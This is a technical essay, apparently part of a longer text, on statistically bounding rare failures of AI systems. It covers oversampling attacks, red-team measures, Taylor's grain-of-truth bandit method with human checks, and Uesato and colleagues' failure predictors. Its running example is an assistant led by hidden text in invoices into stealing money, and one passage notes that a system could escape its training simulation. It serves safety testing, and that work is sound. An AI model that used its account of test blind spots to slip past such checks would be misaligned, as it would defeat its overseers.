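For some systems, a tester can describe deployment with a formula. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. A simulator generates each image from two numbers, the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway, and the network fails if it does not detect the runway. An operational model p gives the probability of each pair of numbers x in real flying. Since the tester also chooses the formula for the proposal q, they can compute the weight p(x)/q(x) directly.

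Each test requires a simulator run, so Moss and colleagues fit a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results so far and use it to predict where the detector fails. They choose further tests where the surrogate is uncertain, where it predicts a boundary between success and failure, and inside the regions where it predicts failures. They then estimate the failure probability on the surrogate, which takes little compute to evaluate. The estimate depends on the surrogate being right between the tested points, on p describing real approaches, and on the two numbers being enough to predict whether the detector fails. If low sun or a wet runway can make the detector fail and the simulator never varies them, the estimate leaves out those failures.

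Nobody can describe a user's mailbox with two numbers. A language model assigns a probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words), so a tester could train one model on ordinary traffic and another on attacks, then divide the second model's probability for a message by the first's. But small errors multiply too. If the first model underestimates the probability of each token in a 500-token message by only 2%, it underestimates the probability of the whole message by a factor of about 20,000, and the ratio is too large by the same factor. The probabilities are exact only when the randomness comes from the tested model itself, as in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which estimates the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed query.

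### Testing attacks as a separate group

A log can also supply something much simpler than a ratio for every input: the attack share α, the fraction of deployment inputs that are attacks. Let μ_A be the chance that the system fails on an attack, drawn as attackers send them, and μ_B the chance that it fails on an ordinary input. Then

μ = α·μ_A + (1−α)·μ_B.

The tester runs N_A attacks and N_B ordinary inputs and sees no failure. This is the reactor case of Bishop and Povyakalo with two classes, so the values of μ_A and μ_B that remain satisfy

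N_A·μ_A + N_B·μ_B ≤ ln(1/δ).

Under this limit, μ is largest when only one group has failures. If they all come from attacks, μ is at most ln(1/δ)·α/N_A. If they all come from ordinary inputs, it is at most ln(1/δ)·(1−α)/N_B. The overall bound is the larger of the two:

μ ≤ ln(1/δ) · max( α/N_A , (1−α)/N_B ).

The first figure also bounds failures caused by attacks, and the second bounds failures on ordinary inputs, whether or not the other group has any failures. All of these bounds hold simultaneously at the stated confidence because they follow from the same inequality.

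Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the assistant's requests is an attack, and the maker runs 10,000 tests in each group without a theft. The probability that a request is an attack and causes a theft is then at most 3 in a billion, or three expected thefts over the billion requests. For thefts on ordinary requests, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 expected thefts, and the limit on all thefts is no better. The overall limit would have been almost the same if the maker had run no attack tests.

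Oversampling attacks therefore gives no information about failures on ordinary inputs. It is still very useful for estimating failures on attacks, since finding 10,000 attacks in ordinary traffic would take about a billion requests. But a company that reports the 3 in a billion as the assistant's overall failure probability is wrong by a factor of up to 100,000.

| Clean attack tests | Clean ordinary tests | Limit for failures caused by attacks | Limit for all failures |
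|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 in a billion | 3 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 3 in a billion | 3 in a million |
| 10,000 | 300 million | 3 in a billion | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,000 | 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |

Ordinary requests are plentiful, so the testing in the last two rows is demanding but possible when a program can judge the outcomes. The maker can instead make failure impossible on most ordinary requests, for example by giving the assistant access to the payment system only when the user has asked it to pay a bill. Requests handled without that access then need no tests.

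### Which attacks, and in what proportions

The limit on μ_A is valid only if the test attacks come in the same proportions as real ones. Suppose that 60% of real attacks on the assistant are invoices with hidden text, 39% are forged messages from a colleague, and 1% are calendar invitations. The testers find invitations more interesting, so they run 10,000 attack tests with 6,000 invitations and only 100 invoices. Even if all 10,000 are clean, the assistant could still fail on 3% of invoices, because at that rate 100 invoice tests would all be clean about 5% of the time. The limit for failures caused by attacks is then 1.8 in 10 million, 60 times higher than with matching proportions.

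The same reasoning applies to single inputs, which is why k is the smallest ratio and not an average. A sampler may draw strange strings of symbols a million times as often as they occur in use. But if the assistant fails only on one polite sentence, which the sampler draws ten times as often as users write it, oversampling the strings does not help find the failure, and 30,000 clean tests bound μ at 1 in 100,000. Nobody knows before the test which input will cause a failure, so the bound has to assume it is the one with the smallest ratio.

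Averaging over the classes gives limits that are too low. Bishop and Povyakalo cite an older formula by Ehrenberger that adds up a contribution from every class. In their five-class example, one class has only six tests and turns out to be far more common than expected. The formula gives a limit of about 2 in 1,000, but the correct limit is 40 in 1,000.

A tester who does not know the proportions can compensate by running more tests. If no class makes up more than a share p_max of deployment inputs, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula requires ln(1/δ)·p_max divided by the target in every class. For the assistant, suppose there are 20 kinds of attack and the maker knows only that no kind exceeds 1 in 100,000 requests. To limit thefts caused by attacks to 1 in 100 million, the maker then needs 3,000 tests of each kind, or 60,000 in all, whatever mixture the attackers use. If the proportions were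 known, 3,000 tests in total would be enough. The tests of each kind must still resemble what attackers send, and any kind that nobody has listed goes untested.

### Estimating the attack share

Developers usually measure attacks with a classifier that flags suspicious requests. If the classifier catches a share t of attacks and raises a false alarm on a share f of ordinary requests, the fraction of traffic that it flags is

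φ = α·t + (1−α)·f.

False alarms can only raise φ, so α is at most φ/t. Missed attacks lower φ, and correcting for them requires knowing t.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports such a figure from Anthropic. Its classifier looks for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and flagged 0.05% of the traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Three other versions flagged between 0.036% and 0.073%. These are values of φ, and the paper does not divide them into real attacks and false alarms. The flags could all be false alarms. If they were all real attacks and the classifier missed half of the attacks, the 0.05% figure would put α at 1 in 1,000. At that upper value, 10,000 clean attack tests limit failures caused by attacks to 3 in 10 million, a bound a hundred times weaker than the one in the example with α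 at 1 in 100,000.

Williams and colleagues report OpenAI's failure rates per 100,000 turns, which range from 3.7 for self-harm to 322 for fabricated facts in GPT-5.4. These rates count answers in which the model misbehaved, across all kinds of requests, so they estimate μ for fairly common failures but don't estimate α.

Reviewers can bound α directly by reading a random sample of requests. Plain sampling is practical here because attacks are much more common than successful attacks. Suppose reviewers read 300,000 requests, which takes about 830 hours at ten seconds each, and find no attacks. Suppose the assistant then passes all 3,000 attack tests. At 97.5% confidence for each bound, α is at most 1.2 in 100,000 and μ_A is at most 1.2 in 1,000. Multiplying these bounds limits thefts caused by attacks to 1.5 in 100 million requests, at 95% confidence overall. Plain testing would need about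 200 million runs without a failure to establish the same limit.

A tester can learn little about what attackers do from a log that contains few attacks. If 1 request in 100,000 is an attack, a log of 10 million requests contains about 100 attacks. A type of attack that makes up 1% of the total has a 37% chance of not appearing among those 100.

An attack that nobody notices, such as a forged invoice that looks genuine to both the classifier and the reviewers, counts as an ordinary request. The limit on all failures still holds as long as the ordinary tests come from real traffic that nobody has cleaned by hand, because those tests then include unnoticed attacks in their true proportion. The much lower limit for attacks covers only recognisable ones.

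When the attack share α is uncertain, the tester should use its highest plausible value. Extra attack tests protect against an underestimate, as extra tests of a rare emergency do for a reactor. The third row of the table uses 10,000 attack tests where 3,000 would have been enough, so α can rise from 1 to 3.3 in 100,000 before the limit on all failures increases. Such a margin may not last, because attackers can send more attacks after release than they did while the maker kept the log.

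### Why a red team's effort does not give a factor

Nobody knows Q(x) for the messages that a human red team writes, so nobody can compute its ratio to P(x). Developers therefore report other measures of a red team's work. Ziegler and colleagues' work on a story filter is a careful early example.

Ziegler and colleagues wanted a classifier that would almost never miss an injury described in a passage. They hired contractors to write passages with injuries that it would miss, and trained new versions on the passages that succeeded. Some contractors worked unaided, while others had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements. Ziegler and colleagues write that very low failure rates are hard to measure, and propose two proxies, the failure rate on collections of attacks and the difficulty of finding a new attack. Before the training,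 contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure unaided and 13 with the tool. Afterwards, they took 44 minutes unaided and 26 with the tool.

The training made no visible difference on the random continuations. Of the 100,033 labelled ones, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of these. By the Clopper–Pearson method, both have a 95% upper limit of about 6 in 100,000 for the chance that a random continuation is injurious and the classifier misses it. With only two misses each, the true probabilities could still be quite different.

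If a contractor makes one attempt every m minutes and each succeeds with probability q, a success takes m/q minutes on average, so at a constant pace the doubled time suggests that q halved. The failure probability μ may have changed by a different factor, because q is a probability under the contractors' unknown Q. To get μ, the tester has to divide q by the average ratio with which the contractors oversampled the failing inputs, and the training changed which inputs fail. If it removed mainly failures that contractors like to look for and that the story program rarely produces, μ hardly changed. The time can also change when μ stays the same. Contractors took 44 minutes to beat the final classifier without the tool and 26 with it, although its failure probability was the same in both cases.

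Ziegler told Filan that the contractors relied on a handful of strategies and probably did not explore the full space. Members of the research team, who searched differently, found more blatant failures with the same tool.

Four years later, the measures are much the same. Cunningham and colleagues describe their final system's robustness by citing over 1,700 hours of red-teaming and a rate of 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries. That rate covers only the red team's queries, so it is not the probability of failure in ordinary use.

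Williams and colleagues list failure rates for OpenAI's models both in production and on sets of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Such comparisons between selected attacks and real use are rare. For violent content, GPT-5.4 failed about 1,200 times as often on the difficult prompts as in production. For sexual content, the ratio was about 60. For advice on non-violent crimes, the model failed on none of the difficult prompts but failed 11 times per 100,000 turns in production. A tester who applied the ratio for violent content to sexual content would have predicted about a twentieth of the actual production rate.

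A red team can still supply the attacks for the two-group bound if the tester also assumes that the team's attacks succeed at least as often as those of real attackers. Then q is at least μ_A, so an upper limit on q is also an upper limit on μ_A. This assumption is plausible when the team is skilled and the real attackers are clumsy. It fails if the attackers have found a trick that the team has not, and no number of clean tests from that team would reveal this. Variations on one strategy count as a single test, as paraphrases do.

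## What if the tester has only a rough guess at where the failures lie?

A red team cannot compute Q(x)/P(x) for its messages, but its members can usually guess which messages would cause a failure if any did. For example, they might think the assistant is much more likely to send money to a stranger after reading an invoice with hidden text than after a question about the weather. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, found a way to turn such a guess into a guarantee. *Online Learning 2*, a post about her idea, shows that under certain conditions the number of tests depends on how good the guess is, not on how rare the failures are.

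### A guess with a grain of truth

Suppose someone could list every failure in an endless deployment and pick one at random. The input behind it would follow the risk distribution, which is P conditioned on a failure:

F(x) = P(x)·f(x) / μ.

F(x) is the share of all failures that the input x causes. If half of all thefts come from forged invoices, F gives those invoices a total probability of one half, however often thefts happen.

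Nobody knows F, so the tester draws from a guess at it, and this guess is the test distribution Q. The tester assumes that, for some known number a, every input satisfies

Q(x) ≥ F(x) / a.

A rough guess Q contains a grain of truth if it gives every input at least 1/a of the probability that the true distribution of failures, F, gives it, where a is the grain-of-truth constant. Since F and Q each sum to one, a cannot be below 1, and a = 1 means the guess is exactly right. With a = 1,000, the guess may give an input that causes half of all failures a probability as low as 1 in 2,000.

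Suppose the assistant always responds to the same input in the same way, so f(x) is 0 or 1. The inputs on which it fails have a total probability of 1 under F and therefore at least 1/a under Q. If any failures exist under P, each draw from the guess hits one with probability at least 1/a. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a run of N clean draws then has a probability below δ once N exceeds

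a·ln(1/δ).

For a = 1,000 and 95% confidence, this is about 3,000 tests without a failure. They support the conclusion that μ is exactly zero. Ruling out a failure that occurs once in 10²⁰ requests takes no more tests than ruling out one that occurs once in a million.

The result changes if the assistant can respond differently to the same input. A draw from the guess then fails with probability at least f̄/a, where f̄ is the average of f(x) under F. If the assistant fails on each dangerous message only one time in 50, the tester needs 150,000 clean tests instead of 3,000. The guess therefore helps when failures are rare because few inputs trigger them, but not when they are rare because the system seldom fails on any given input.

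### How much the assumption claims

For a deterministic system, F(x) = P(x)/μ on every failing input, so the assumption becomes Q(x)/P(x) ≥ 1/(aμ). The oversampling factor k is therefore at least 1/(aμ), which is within a factor a of the ceiling 1/μ. Putting this k into the zero-failure bound gives μ ≤ aμ·ln(1/δ)/N. If μ is positive, it cancels from both sides, and the inequality holds only if N ≤ a·ln(1/δ).

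A tester who claims a fixed k makes a much weaker assumption, as the number of clean tests needed to exclude a given μ shows:

| Failure probability to exclude | Factor k implied by a = 1,000 | Clean tests with a = 1,000 | Clean tests with k fixed at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 billion | 3,000 | 300 million |

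With a fixed a, the sampler has to find rare failures as easily as common ones. This can be a reasonable requirement, because an opinion about where thefts would happen need not change with how often they happen. But it is hard to meet when the failures are narrow. If the assistant fails on exactly one message, F gives that message a probability of 1, and the guess must give it a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. No distribution can do this for more than 1,000 different messages. The requirement is much easier to meet for a broad failure, such as obeying any instruction in white type, because F then spreads over an enormous number of invoices. The guess can spread over them too, as long as it gives each invoice at least a thousandth of the probability that F gives it.

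A tester can form a guess by writing several descriptions of how the failures might be distributed and choosing one at random for each draw. If there are m descriptions and one of them gives every failing input at least 1/c of its true share, the mixture has a grain-of-truth constant, a, of at most m·c. With twenty descriptions, one of them right to within a factor of 50, a = 1,000. Adding twenty more only doubles the number of tests, so each implausible idea adds fairly little testing.

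### Choosing among several candidate systems

*Online Learning 2* considers a learner that must find a system that is both useful and safe among K candidates, which is harder than checking one system. The post treats this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and observes the result. Here each arm is a candidate system, such as one trained version of the assistant.

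On input x, candidate i earns a reward R(x,i) between 0 and b and carries a catastrophic risk C(x,i), which is the candidate's own f(x). Its payoff is

M(x,i) = R(x,i) − C(x,i)/τ,

where τ is the risk tolerance. If the highest reward b is 1 and τ is 1 in 100 million, one theft cancels the value of 100 million perfectly handled requests.

The learner begins with an exploration phase, in which failures do no harm because they happen in a simulation or because human overseers only review the actions a candidate proposes. It then picks one candidate to deploy, whose average payoff under P should be within ε of the best candidate's, with confidence 1−δ. The post assumes that the learner knows P, that it has a guess Qᵢ with a grain of truth for every candidate, and that at least one candidate never fails on any input. For the assistant, that candidate might be a version that declines to make payments.

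The standard solution is Median Elimination, an algorithm by Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour that tests all remaining arms, discards the worse half and repeats. If the learner draws its test inputs from P, single payoffs range from −1/τ to b, and the number of steps is of the order of

K·(b + 1/τ)²·ln(1/δ) / ε².

For ten candidates, with b = 1, τ = 1 in 100 million, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 3 × 10¹⁹ steps, leaving out a constant factor.

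Taylor's learner draws two inputs at each step. It measures the reward on an input x from P and the risk on an input x′ from the guess. It then computes a surrogate payoff, a stand-in for the true one:

Sᵢ = R(x,i) − min( a(ε+b), P(x′)·C(x′,i) / (Qᵢ(x′)·τ) ).

The right-hand entry in the minimum is the penalty multiplied by its importance weight. The left-hand entry, a(ε+b), is a cap on that penalty. Surrogate payoffs can only range from −a(ε+b) to b, so the number of steps falls to the order of

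K·(b + a(ε+b))²·ln(1/δ) / ε².

The risk tolerance τ no longer appears in the formula. With a = 1,000, the example takes about 3.6 billion steps. Both formulas square the range, so the gain is the square of the ratio of the two ranges, about 8 billion in this case. The post incorrectly describes the gain as the ratio itself.

### Why the cap does not hide a dangerous candidate

A cap on the penalty can make a bad candidate seem better than it is, but it doesn't do this to any candidate that the learner would choose. By the post's theorem, if a candidate's expected surrogate payoff is within ε of the best, that payoff equals the candidate's true expected payoff.

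Let L be a candidate's true average penalty, which is its failure probability divided by τ. By the definition of the risk distribution, P(x′)·C(x′,i) equals F(x′)·τ·L. The weighted penalty on x′ is therefore L·F(x′)/Q(x′), which is at most a·L by the grain of truth. If L is at most ε+b, no penalty exceeds the cap, so the candidate's surrogate and true payoffs agree on average.

Now take a candidate with L above ε+b. Its expected capped penalty is an average over draws from Q, which can be rewritten as an average over F if each term is multiplied by Q/F. This turns the expected penalty into the average, under F, of

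min( a(ε+b)·Q(x′)/F(x′), L ).

Since a·Q/F is at least 1 everywhere, the left-hand entry is never below ε+b, and L is above ε+b by assumption, so the expected penalty is at least ε+b. The reward is at most b, so the surrogate payoff is at most −ε. The candidate that never fails has a surrogate payoff of at least 0, because it has no penalty and rewards are never negative. The dangerous candidate's surrogate payoff is therefore at least ε below the best, and the theorem does not apply to it. The post gives the same argument in reverse, starting from a near-best candidate and deducing that its L is below ε+b.

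One more step, which the post leaves to the reader, shows that the chosen candidate is also near-best in the original problem. A cap can only raise a payoff, so the best surrogate payoff is at least as high as the best true payoff. A candidate within ε of the former, whose own two payoffs agree, must be within ε of the latter. (A candidate that never fails has no risk distribution, since μ is zero in the denominator, but its penalty is zero either way.)

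In the example, the cap is 1,100. A version of the assistant that steals once in a billion requests has an average penalty of 0.1, and none of its weighted penalties can exceed 100. Another version steals once in 10,000 requests and has an average penalty of 10,000. If the guess gives each of its failing inputs exactly a thousandth of the true share, one draw in 1,000 hits a failure and incurs a penalty of 1,100. Even with the cap, the penalty averages 1.1 per draw, which is more than the highest possible reward.

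The theorem guarantees that the chosen candidate's failure probability is below τ(ε+b), which is 1.1 in 100 million here. The proof also works without a perfectly safe candidate. If the safest one has an average penalty L₀, the learner can raise the cap to a(ε+b+L₀), and every step still holds. This matters because, as the sequel *Online Learning 3* points out, many systems can avoid catastrophes by doing nothing, but a self-driving car in traffic cannot.

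### Does the cost have to grow with the square of a?

Ruling out failures in one system took about 3a tests, but the formula for choosing among candidates contains a². Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose earlier work on red teams the post cites, asked about this difference in the comments. He thought the result resembled checking a single arm by drawing repeatedly from the guess, which takes only a number of tests proportional to a. He suspected the analysis had not used the fact that the target failure probability is zero.

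Taylor replied that the square was "almost certainly unnecessary" and that nobody had tried hard to remove it. She noted that the weighted penalties for the best arms have a low average, so their estimate should vary much less than the range suggests. A bandit algorithm designed for such estimates would need fewer steps.

Her sketch works if it uses the variance of the penalties instead of their range, as Bernstein-type inequalities do. For a candidate with L at most ε+b, the penalties lie between 0 and a(ε+b) and average at most ε+b, so their variance is at most a(ε+b)². A worse candidate can have a larger variance, but its penalty is easier to recognise as too high. The number of steps is then on the order of K·a·(ε+b)²·ln(1/δ)/ε², which is about 3.6 million in the example instead of 3.6 billion.

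Christiano recommended the simplest algorithm that shows the behaviour of interest, which here would be to test each candidate on draws from its guess and reject it at the first failure. With δ split among ten candidates, each needs about 5,300 clean tests, or 53,000 in all. The learner then picks the survivor with the highest reward. This method takes far fewer tests, but it would reject a very useful candidate for a failure that occurs once in 10¹⁵ requests. Taylor saw this as the main difference between the methods, because hers aims for a chosen trade-off between reward and catastrophe rather than a failure probability of zero. She agreed that they coincide when τ is zero. For thefts from users' accounts, the assistant's maker would probably prefer the simpler method.

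### Christiano's question about 100,000 answers a day

The grain-of-truth assumption resembles one that Christiano made earlier in a post on active learning, the study of which examples a learner should ask a person about. He described a program that answers 100,000 questions a day in place of a person, who has time to answer only one. A day is bad if any of the program's answers is unacceptable. The task is to choose the person's question to minimize the number of bad days.

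Christiano measured errors by log loss, a score in bits that grows as the program gives the right answer a lower probability. He assumed that over any sequence of questions the program loses at most 10 bits more than a predictor that is good enough. He also assumed that if a day's expected excess is below 1 bit, every answer that day is acceptable. A day with an unacceptable answer therefore has an expected excess of at least 1 bit, spread over 100,000 questions. One randomly chosen question a day may reveal on average only 1/100,000 of a bit, so using up the 10 bits can take a million such days.

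He doubted that any method could guarantee fewer than about 1,000. Suppose 2¹⁰, or 1,024, models are equally plausible, and each gives an odd answer to a different question. Someone looking for the faulty answer may have to ask about these questions one by one. A tester who knows 1,024 messages, any one of which might be the only trigger, faces the same problem. Spreading the tests evenly over the messages gives a guess with a = 1,024, and no other guess does better in the worst case.

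Christiano said he would be happy with any limit that did not depend on the number of questions per day. Taylor's limit qualifies because it depends on a and not on 1/τ. In Christiano's problem, such a limit exists if the program keeps an explicit list of hypotheses and at least one in a thousand of them is good enough. The person then answers the question on which the hypotheses disagree most. Christiano did not know how to extend this to programs whose hypotheses nobody can list, such as modern neural networks. A tester who wants to derive a from the assistant's inner workings faces the same obstacle.

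In 2016 Christiano also described training as a game between a system and an adversary that plays the part of the environment. Before each real episode, they must play N rounds in a row without a catastrophe. If the adversary causes one, the system trains on that round and the count restarts. Christiano hoped for an adversary so capable that if it could not cause a catastrophe, the real environment could not either. He thought the approach had serious problems and would not work on its own, but might work in combination with others.

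The grain of truth specifies how capable the adversary must be. An adversary that finds failures only as often as they occur in the environment is no better than plain sampling. To justify the hope at 95% confidence, the adversary must succeed with probability at least 3/N per round for any μ above zero, however small. A guess with a = N/3 meets this requirement.

### What happens if the guess is wrong

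*Online Learning 2* says its requirements are very tricky to meet, and that the main difficulty is finding a guess that has a grain of truth for all candidates on all inputs. How serious this is depends on how the tester wants to use the guess.

A tester who only wants to know whether one system has any failures needs much less than the formal assumption. The guess only has to give the failing inputs a total probability of at least 1/a. Suppose the assistant obeys hidden text in invoices and in calendar invitations, and each causes half of the thefts. A guess that gives each failing invoice a thousandth of its share of the thefts and omits invitations still produces a failure at least once in 2,000 draws on average. The system then fails the test because of the invoices, and its maker learns that it is unsafe.

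Once the maker retrains the assistant on those invoices, the new version may fail only on invitations. The guess never produces invitations, so the new version will pass any number of tests. Repairs remove the failures that the guess covers and leave the others, so the assumption has to hold for every version, not just the first one tested. A trigger that no member of the red team could produce would be missing from the guess from the start.

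The capped penalty makes such an error harder to notice. Suppose the tester believes that a is 1,000, but under the guess, the failing inputs get only a millionth of their true share. The version that steals once in 10,000 requests then produces a failure once in a million draws. Each failure incurs the capped penalty of 1,100, so the average penalty is about 0.001 instead of the true 10,000, and the version looks almost perfectly safe. Without the cap, the weighted average would still be right over enough draws, but a tester would need millions to see one failure.

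A tester who doubts the guess can mix it with ordinary traffic. If half of the draws come from P, the constant a at most doubles, from 1,000 to 2,000, and the tester needs 6,000 clean tests instead of 3,000. But every input then appears at least half as often as in deployment. Even if the guess is worthless, those 6,000 clean tests still give a weak limit on μ of 1 in 1,000.

The post's other practical concern is that P may be hard to know. This matters only when choosing among candidates, where the learner weights each penalty by P(x′)/Q(x′). A tester who only wants to rule out failures needs neither number and can draw inputs from the guess and count failures, so a human red team could in principle serve as the sampler. The tester relies instead on a claim about a, which no failure-free test run can confirm.

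If a is very large, sampling is impractical even when the guess is sound. A red team that would find an existing failure once in a trillion attempts corresponds to a = 10¹² and would need 3 trillion clean tests. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats the red team as a process that produces inputs. It aims to use the structure of the network to estimate the probability that this process produces a catastrophic input, even if it never does so in practice. In one illustration, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active with probability 1/100, multiplying the probabilities gives 10⁻⁴⁰. This assumes that the features are independent, and if they tend to occur together, the true probability could be far higher. At the time of the paper, the center's methods had not beaten baselines that use importance sampling in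 its experiments.

### When failures during testing do harm

Taylor's method also relies on a harmless exploration phase. According to the post, if the system can escape its training simulation, the learner can no longer safely let it fail there.

*Online Learning 3* no longer separates exploration from deployment or assumes a fixed distribution P. Instead, an adversary chooses the rewards and risks at every step, after seeing the learner's probabilities of picking each arm. The learner flips a biased coin at each step. On heads, it observes the chosen arm's reward and risk but receives no payoff, as if a person had read the assistant's proposed payment and stopped it. On tails, the action takes effect and the learner receives the payoff without seeing it.

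The ideal probability of heads is C/(zτ), or 1 if that is smaller, where z is the penalty the learner tolerates on a single step. With z = 10 and τ = 1 in 100 million, the person would check a tenth of the requests that carry a risk of 1 in 100 million, and all requests with a risk of 1 in 10 million or more. The learner does not know C, so it works from estimates of the ideal probability. The grain of truth now requires that these estimates are never too low and that their total is at most H times the ideal total, for some constant H.

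Under these assumptions, both the number of checks and the payoff lost relative to the best arm grow in proportion to T^(5/6) over T steps. Neither depends on τ, which the post puts at around 10⁻²⁰. Ignoring constant factors, a million requests require about 100,000 checks and a billion require about 32 million, so the share of requests that need checking falls only from 10% to 3% as use grows a thousandfold. The post describes the bound as loose, with the hope of improving it to something nearer T^(2/3). It also notes that the risk estimates would be very difficult to obtain and would probably take a lot of data from simulations or human operators.

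The checks are still harmless in this model, because nothing happens on a step that the person checks. A learner that can discover a catastrophe only by causing it is in a much worse position. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) argues that trial and error alone is then hopeless, since any untried action might be disastrous and the learner cannot tell which ones are. The paper lets the learner ask a mentor, and proves that in general any algorithm must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that the learner can learn, the questions can become rarer over time.

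A mentor may not be available, so *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) lets the learner abstain at any step instead. A cautious algorithm can learn when acting is safe if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Abstaining serves the same purpose as the candidate that never fails in Taylor's proof. For the assistant, this would mean leaving an unfamiliar invoice unpaid, which would take up some of the user's time but could not send money to a stranger.

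## How much testing has it saved for simulated robots and cars?

To oversample failures, a tester first has to guess which inputs cause them. For a simulated robot, that guess can come from records of its failures during training. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used such records to test two agents (systems that act in an environment).

The first agent drives a car in a racing simulator called TORCS. Each episode, or test run, takes place on a randomly generated track, and the agent fails if it hits a wall. The second agent controls a simulated human body that starts in a random standing pose, and the agent fails if the body's head drops below 70 centimetres. The track or starting pose is the input x, and the simulator's random generator defines P. The outcome can vary between runs with the same x.

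The humanoid fails about once in 110,000 episodes. Its training took just under 300,000 episodes, and a tester who ran that many random test episodes would still have about a 6.5% chance of seeing no failures.

### A predictor trained on weaker versions

Learning to predict the finished humanoid's failures from its own episodes would require many failures, and it fails only once every 110,000 episodes on average. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a neural network, the AVF, on episodes already recorded during the agent's training, when its earlier versions failed far more often. The AVF takes in the start condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, and outputs an estimated probability of failure, f̂(x).

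The sampler draws starts from P and filters them like the recorded requests described earlier. It accepts each start with probability r(x) = f̂(x)^α, where the tester chooses α, and runs episodes only from accepted starts. Unlike a log of requests, a simulator can produce new tracks and poses with almost no computation. Each failure counts with weight 1/f̂(x)^α, and the tester multiplies the average over the episodes by the mean acceptance probability, which can be measured without running any episodes.

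The method assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail on similar starts to the finished agent, though not necessarily as often. If the predictor f̂ is ten times too high on every start, the error cancels and the distribution of accepted starts is unchanged. But if the finished agent fails on poses that its predecessors handled well, the predictor gives those poses low values and the sampler rarely picks them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is then insufficient, and suggest running random tests alongside it, which at most doubles the amount of testing. An outside tester who receives only the finished agent also lacks the training records used to fit the predictor.

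### Why the best exponent is 1/2

When outcomes are random, accepting starts in proportion to their probability of failure (α = 1) can be no better than random testing.

The variance of the estimate depends on the average squared contribution of a draw, which is the sum of P(x)²·f(x)/Q(x) over all starts. If the predictor is exact and Q is proportional to P·f^α, this sum equals

E[f^α] · E[f^(1−α)],

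where both averages are over P. Swapping α and 1−α changes nothing, so α = 1 gives the same result as α = 0, which is random testing, provided every start has at least some chance of failing. The minimum lies halfway between them, at α = 1/2. This is the best choice of Q given earlier, which Uesato and colleagues derive from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Suppose 1% of poses are hard and fail once in 100 runs, while the rest fail once in a million. With α = 1, about 99% of the episodes start from hard poses, and failures become about 98 times as common as in random testing. But each failure from an easy pose now has a weight of about 101, and these rare failures change the estimate so much that its variance is no lower than with random testing. With α = 1/2, half of the episodes start from easy poses, and testing needs about 1/25 as many episodes as random testing.

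If the same start always led to the same outcome, f would be 0 or 1 and the exponent α would make no difference. With an imperfect predictor, the best α may differ from 1/2. Uesato and colleagues suggest a larger value if the predictor overestimates failure and a smaller one if it underestimates it.

### Finding one failure and measuring the rate

The same predictor can also search for a single failure. The searcher draws 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, runs the one with the highest f̂, and repeats the process until the agent fails. These are the numbers of episodes that Uesato and colleagues report, with medians over five agents for the searches:

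| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate μ within a factor of 3, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate μ within a factor of 3, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The savings in the first two rows are medians of the five agents' individual ratios, so they differ slightly from the ratio of the medians. Finding a humanoid failure took 77 hours of computing time with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, or 76 minutes including the predictor's training.

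A search succeeds once it finds one bad start, so it can concentrate on the worst starts and skip every other kind of failure. The fastest search would run the single worst start repeatedly. But an estimate of μ has to include all failures in the right proportions, so the sampler must keep trying starts that look fairly safe.

The saving of 3,100 is therefore not an oversampling factor k. When the searcher picks the predictor's top-ranked pose out of 10,000, a pose ranked above 99.9% of all poses comes up less than half as often as in random testing. A pose in the middle of the ranking almost never comes up. If the searcher found no failures, the zero-failure bound would not usefully limit μ, because k could be close to zero.

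A simpler search replays the starts on which the agent failed during training. For the median humanoid, this found a failure after about 10,000 episodes. But one of the five humanoids had learned to handle all of those starts while still failing on others, so finding its failures required going back to random testing.

To check the estimates against the true failure probability μ, Uesato and colleagues ran 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes, which gave μ to within about 5% for driving and 20% for the humanoid. They then repeated each method many times and counted how often its estimate fell outside the range from μ/3 to 3μ. The 95% in their result is the share of repeated runs that landed inside that range for these particular agents. A tester could not use it as a confidence level for a new agent, and the method gives an estimate, not a guaranteed upper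 bound. A factor of 3 is also a loose standard. At one failure in 110,000, the 510,000 random episodes contain fewer than five failures on average.

The long runs are good evidence that the predictor had not missed a large share of the failures. The same check would not work for a failure with a probability of one in a billion, because 20 million episodes would almost certainly contain none.

Even a rough estimate can help in choosing between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. Random testing produced no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no way to rank those 36. The version chosen using predictor-based estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so the last version would have been a poor choice.

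### Reaching a rare failure through intermediate scores

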